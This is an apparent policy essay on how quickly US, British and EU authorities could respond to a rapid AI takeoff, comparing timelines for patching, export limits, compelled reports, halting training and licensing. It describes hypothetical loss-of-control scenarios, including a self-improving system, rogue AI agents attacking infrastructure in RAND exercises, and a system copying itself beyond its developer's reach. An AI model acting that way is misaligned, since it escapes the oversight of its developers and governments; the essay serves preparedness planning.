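China requires providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes these rules as a foundation for emergency preparedness. The rules give officials an established relationship with the companies. But the assessments cover matters such as socialist values and discrimination, and they are tied to release, which may come long after a model has begun to speed up research.

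Wasil and colleagues suggest supplementing written reports by interviewing researchers at the top three to five developers every month or so, because those researchers are often the first to notice an unexpected jump in capability. They also want a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. In their scenario, several employees are worried but don't know whom to contact.

Those employees would also need legal protection. California generally protects workers who report that a company has broken the law, but a company can begin a takeoff without breaking any. SB 53 also covers warnings about catastrophic risks, but only from staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks, so an engineer on the training team might not qualify. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would protect anyone who reported a substantial and specific danger from AI. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock were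 still urging Congress to pass it or something like it.

The government needs people who can interpret the warnings. CAISI received only $10–20 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Egan and colleagues recommend $59.2 million a year, which would pay for about 100 staff. They also recommend that officials report to Congress on AI and national security every quarter. A three-month takeoff could happen between two of those reports, but Congress could set triggers for extra reports.

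### Practising the decision

CISA ran two exercises on AI incidents in 2024, the first of which included the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft and OpenAI. The exercises led to a guide on sharing information about AI security incidents, which CISA published in January 2025, seven months after the first exercise. RAND has simulated something closer to a takeoff. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers during a "robot insurgency".

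An exercise could also test the law directly. Officials would receive ambiguous evidence from an imaginary company and have to produce an order they could actually sign. Other participants could play the company's lawyers and a judge. The organisers would record how many hours it took everyone to agree there was an emergency, and how many more to find a suitable statute. They should vary the scenario, since Britain's influenza exercise did not prepare it for a lockdown.

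### Could a government abuse these powers?

Giving a government new powers in advance also gives them to whoever is in office later. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook on Executive Orders and Presidential Directives* argues that presidential power grew during wars and economic crises and never returned to its earlier limits. Expiry dates are a limited safeguard because legislators can remove them, as Congress did in March 2006 when it made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary surveillance powers permanent.

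Bullock (2026) accepts part of this objection, admitting that officials might abuse new powers. Winter and Bullock reply that the measures they recommend, such as reporting duties and safety tests, would be hard to turn against political enemies. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, though someone would first have to develop reliable tests of whether a system does so.

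Their reply works partly because they leave out the most dangerous power. Reports and tests would shorten the recognition lag, but officials who recognised a takeoff would still need authority to stop it. If no suitable statute existed, they would probably stretch another one to cover the situation. Winter and Bullock make a similar point about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They think the government was abusing powers meant for wars and foreign adversaries, but that a real emergency might require the same kinds of action.

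A narrow power to pause training could therefore be safer than leaving officials to improvise, but only if it replaced the broader powers. Congress could make it the only legal way to halt a training run and include the limits from the example above. Otherwise a president would have one more statute to choose from. Declaring a national emergency already gives a president more than 130 special powers, according to Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power.

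It also matters whether a power continues or lapses when Congress does nothing. Under the original National Emergencies Act of 1976, a majority in each chamber could end an emergency without the president's agreement. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has needed either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A power that lapses unless Congress renews it avoids this problem, because Congress can let it end without passing anything the president could veto.

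### Will the threshold still make sense?

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on top of one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. In comments on California policy, LawAI warned that a threshold might also cover models that officials later find need no special attention, and that legislators tend to leave out ways of updating thresholds unless somebody pushes for them.

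Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can change a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But even a hurried American rulemaking takes about five months. The Kill Switch Act would have CISA help update its definitions once a year, and on the present trend AI time horizons would grow about tenfold between updates. A trigger based on a model's capabilities should stay useful longer than one based on its cost. Congress could also exempt updates from notice and comment, as it has for export controls, and limit by statute how far the agency could move the threshold.

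### Too early, or too little?

Some libertarians would rather leave AI to existing laws and voluntary standards. History gives this view some support. Winter and Bullock themselves cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Winter and Bullock answer that preparation mainly costs taxpayers money and hardly slows companies down. This is truer of drafts, exercises and dormant triggers than of frequent reporting and inspections, which could take up the time of the people a developer most needs during an emergency.

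Others think preparation alone is far too little. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the AI industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Winter and Bullock consider sweeping restrictions unwise and unrealistic for now, but argue that people who want them should support preparation in the meantime.

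If a ban were already in force, officials would not have to pass a law or sign a new order during a takeoff. They would still have to notice that a company was breaking the ban, prove it in court and stop the company in time, so the ban would depend on the same inspectors, tests and warnings.

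## Which measures could take effect in two weeks, three months or a year

In a two-week takeoff, the US government could order its own agencies to patch their networks, restrict chip exports and demand information from AI developers, but it probably could not halt a training run. In a three-month takeoff, it could try to halt one, although a court might soon suspend the order. Licensing all frontier developers would take most of a year even if Congress and the responsible agency worked unusually fast. These estimates assume that officials recognise the takeoff within a day. If they take three months to recognise it, every measure would come too late in the two shorter takeoffs.

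### Five questions about any measure

Anyone judging a proposed safeguard can work through five questions:

1. Does the power exist now? Check the statute's expiry date as well as its wording, because some of the strongest powers are temporary. If there is no suitable power, add the time needed to pass a statute, and allow for the possibility that it never passes.
2. Whom does it bind? Write down who would have to do what. If the list leaves out the company that runs the dangerous system, the measure may limit the damage but cannot stop the cause.
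3. What is the earliest effective date? Add up the drafting, the reviews and the legal waiting periods, because the date printed in a rule can be wrong. GAO (2026) found that agencies had published effective dates inconsistent with the 60-day wait for 119 of the 462 major rules they issued between January 2021 and January 2025.
4. What is the earliest compliance date? Compare this date, not the effective date, with the end of the takeoff window. The AI Diffusion Rule passed the third question and failed this one.
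5. Would it survive a challenge? Answer this separately and don't convert the doubt into extra days. A court might leave an order alone or block it on the second day, and an average of the two describes neither case. The doubt matters most for a pause, which works only while it is in force.

### One warning, five responses

Suppose that on day 0 the US government receives credible evidence that an AI system at an American company is rapidly improving itself. The company has not released the system and trains it on rented computers. Officials accept the evidence on day 1, and government lawyers already have drafts of the orders they might need. The day counts below come from the precedents in earlier sections, or are rough guesses where no precedent exists.

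On day 2, CISA could issue an emergency directive giving civilian agencies three days to patch their most exposed systems. CISA would need to suspect a threat to the agencies' own information, which a system this capable would probably pose. The directive would not bind the developer, and some devices would probably stay vulnerable after the deadline, as some did in 2025.

If drafting took three days, the Commerce Department could send letters to the main chipmakers on day 4, and each company would need export licences as soon as it received its letter. The chips already in the developer's rented data centre would stay there. Export limits would mainly slow foreign competitors, which matters more if the government also wants an American company to pause.

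Officials could use the Defense Production Act to subpoena reports from every leading developer on day 4, with answers due a week later. That schedule depends heavily on having a draft ready. The Biden administration took 91 days to go from an executive order to compulsory reports, and at that pace the first reports would arrive on day 92, just after the three-month mark.

Halting the training run is much harder because no federal statute clearly allows it. The government could try to buy the computing time with a priority-rated order to the cloud company. The health department took 12 days to agree on a ventilator contract with General Motors under this power. If this order also took 12 days and the cloud company then took two days to clear its machines, the run would stop on day 15. Officials could also ask the developer on day 1 to stop the run, but the developer could refuse.

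Some officials might prefer to take the system over. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the government bring all development of artificial general intelligence into a single project under its control. It also cites a 2024 report by a federal commission on China that urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build such a system first. A takeover would be at least as legally doubtful as a halt, and it might speed the system up.

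Congress could instead pass a short statute that authorises a halt. If that took 18 days, as the 2008 bank rescue did, and the halt order then gave the developer two days to respond, the run would stop on day 21.

A licensing system needs a statute and then a detailed regulation. Congress took 50 days to pass the TikTok law, which would be very fast for a licensing law, and a hurried rulemaking takes about 152 days. At those speeds, the rule would take effect on day 203. Companies would then have to apply and wait for the agency to decide, which can take 90 days for an export licence. If these decisions took as long, and existing developers could carry on while they waited, the requirement would not fully bind them until day 293.

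| Measure | In force | Compliance | Two weeks | Three months | One year | Legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch federal networks | Day 2 | Day 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Restrict chip exports by letter | Day 4 | Day 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Compel reports | Day 4 | Day 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| Halt the run by buying the computing time | Day 13 | Day 15 | No | Yes | Yes | High |
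| Halt the run under a new statute | Day 19 | Day 21 | No | Yes | Yes | Low, if it passes |
| License all frontier development | Day 203 | Day 293 | No | No | Yes | Moderate |

The purchase of computing time would take effect a day after the two-week limit, but the estimate could easily be off by more than a day. The legal doubt is a bigger problem. If the developer sued and did as well as Anthropic did in California, a judge would block the order on day 40, 27 days after the order began. By then the run would have been stopped for 25 days. A faster judge could suspend the order on day 14, before the cloud company had cleared its machines.

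The statute takes six days longer, but a court would have much less reason to suspend an order under it. Officials could start with the purchase and ask Congress for clear authority at the same time. They should also send the subpoenas first, because the answers would arrive on day 11 and could supply the evidence a judge would want.

Licensing would not take effect within three months even with some help from Congress. Suppose Congress used the statute to direct the agency to issue its rule without proposing it first, and the agency wrote the rule in 57 days, as OSHA did with its vaccine-or-test standard. The rule would take effect on day 108. It would take effect by day 76 only if Congress also passed the statute in 18 days, leaving companies two weeks to get licences before the three months ended.

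If Congress gave no such instruction, the agency could claim good cause, but a court might strike down the rule. The Congressional Research Service says courts are less likely to do that if the agency takes comments afterwards and then replaces the rule with a final one. That could protect a licensing system in the long run, but the final rule would probably come months after a short takeoff had ended.

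The timing of a halt would be different in Europe. Britain passed its steel act in a day, 16 days after the owner announced the closures, so it could plausibly stop a training run within two weeks if the developer was in Britain. The EU would first have to amend the AI Act to cover systems that companies use only internally. The amendment would also have to cover training explicitly, because the Commission's present power concerns a model's availability. If drafting took a week and the remaining steps took 50 days, as they did for the stop-the-clock directive, the amendment would enter into force on day 58. The Commission would then have to hear the developer before requesting restrictions, which it could do on day 72 at the earliest, or around day 110 at the hurried pace estimated earlier.

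### If officials take longer to recognise the takeoff

A one-day recognition lag is realistic when a company publicly discloses a hack and CISA already knows what to do. Evidence from inside an AI laboratory would probably be much less clear. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. A 30-day lag is slightly longer than the three weeks TSA took to act after the Colonial Pipeline attack. A 90-day lag is shorter than the sixteen weeks between the date of the Anthropic models METR reviewed and the publication of its findings.

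The next table changes only the recognition date. The last column gives the latest day on which officials could recognise the takeoff and still get compliance within 90 days.

| Measure | Days from recognition to compliance | Compliance after a 30-day lag | Compliance after a 90-day lag | Latest recognition for a three-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch federal networks | 4 | Day 34 | Day 94 | Day 86 |
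| Restrict chip exports by letter | 3 | Day 33 | Day 93 | Day 87 |
| Compel reports | 10 | Day 40 | Day 100 | Day 80 |
| Halt by buying computing time | 14 | Day 44 | Day 104 | Day 76 |
| Halt under a new statute | 20 | Day 50 | Day 110 | Day 70 |
| License all frontier development | 292 | Day 322 | Day 382 | Too slow in any case |

With a 30-day lag, no measure takes effect within two weeks, but the results for three months and a year don't change. With a 90-day lag, no measure takes effect within three months, and licensing misses the one-year mark by 17 days. All other measures still take effect within a year.

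Apart from licensing, the slowest measure in the table takes only 17 days longer than the fastest. In a three-month takeoff, a government therefore gains more time by recognising the danger a month sooner than by switching to a faster legal instrument. The choice of instrument still greatly affects what the government can achieve and whether a court will allow it.

The table favors statutes because it treats recognition as a single event. One CISA official can sign a directive, but a halt under a new statute requires a House majority and probably 60 senators to accept the evidence. If Congress took 52 days to recognize a takeoff, as the president did with Covid-19, and another 18 to pass the statute, the halt would begin on day 72. That is within three months, but if a vote failed and it took three more weeks to win another, the halt would begin after three months.

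Officials can also take some measures before they are sure a warning is true. Patching a network is sensible even if the warning turns out to be false, and a subpoena might show that it is false. Officials would want much stronger evidence before stopping a company's most valuable project. The lag could therefore be a few days for patching and reports but several weeks for a halt.

### What exercises show about decision time

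No one seems to have published a measurement of how long officials would take to accept that an AI takeoff has begun. Several groups have simulated AI crises with real officials, but the organisers usually decide how fast events unfold.

Smith and colleagues describe four two-hour sessions of RAND's robot insurgency exercises. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and between 10 and 16 participants had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible. The organisers then moved the story forward a week and revealed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The one-week recognition lag was therefore part of the script rather than a result of the exercise.

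The sessions do show why recognition matters. Some participants suspected China and wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. A rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China instead, and participants thought a government could not do both. They could agree on some steps whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also thought the government had little ability to shut down the affected systems and no plan for doing so.

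In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) come closer to explaining the delay. They ran three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to carry out cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed its developer. Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. They had no independent way to test the model and depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

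An agreed threshold and compulsory reports would address two of these problems, though the exercises can't say how many days they would save.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* contains the scenario closest to the hypothetical above. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, and later had to deal with signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence. Officials in a real takeoff would probably also encounter new explanations for the evidence before they had settled on the first one.

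Organisers could measure decision time fairly easily. Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios, so just noting when each group agreed on the cause would produce a useful amount of data. These times would be a lower limit for a real crisis. People in a two-hour exercise, or in the four-hour one that CISA held in 2024 (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024), already know that something has gone wrong, have an expert to brief them and have no other work to do.

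### How far AI would advance in the meantime

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured, they would grow by about 3% by day 5, when agencies would have patched their networks, and by about 14% by day 21, when a halt would begin. By day 293, when developers would need a licence, time horizons would be more than six times as long.

A typical regulation would take even longer. The median major rule in the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* took 401 days from its first listing to publication. Over that period, the time horizon would double about 3.7 times, from 27 hours to about 340, or more than eight working weeks. Only 167 of the 361 rules took less than a year, and these times exclude any delay from lawsuits.

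A thirteenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not make it thirteen times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the tenfold step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, multiplying task length by the same factor added about the same amount of difficulty. If that also holds for tasks of several weeks, AI progress during a 401-day rulemaking would be about as large as the progress from 2-hour tasks to today's 27-hour ones.

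The result is moderately sensitive to the doubling time. If the doubling time were up to 10% longer or shorter, the rise would be between about tenfold and seventeenfold. ErnestScribbler found changes of slightly less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis. The error could be larger if the people who set the human times for the hardest tasks were the most skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not test. In the hypothetical, the trend is also more likely to be too slow than too fast, because it comes from public models and the hypothetical system is rapidly improving itself.

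### What an order can reach

Even a timely order to halt an AI system binds only people and organisations, not the system itself. The developer's staff can comply by shutting down the computers if they still control the system, but they may be unable to if it has copied itself elsewhere. In RAND's exercises, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI agents had spread as widely as in the scenario. A halt therefore has to come before the developer loses control, which could happen well before the end of the takeoff window.

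American orders also have limited force abroad. The Commerce Department can punish an American company that ships chips without a licence, and it can reach some foreign companies that depend on American technology, but it has no inspectors inside Chinese laboratories. In the second half of the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues introduced an open-weight competitor as capable as FlowGPT, with few safeguards. Officials lost the leverage they had over the first developer, because anyone can run an open-weight model without its maker's help. A government that halted its own leading developer on day 21 might face the same problem if a foreign rival were only a few months behind.
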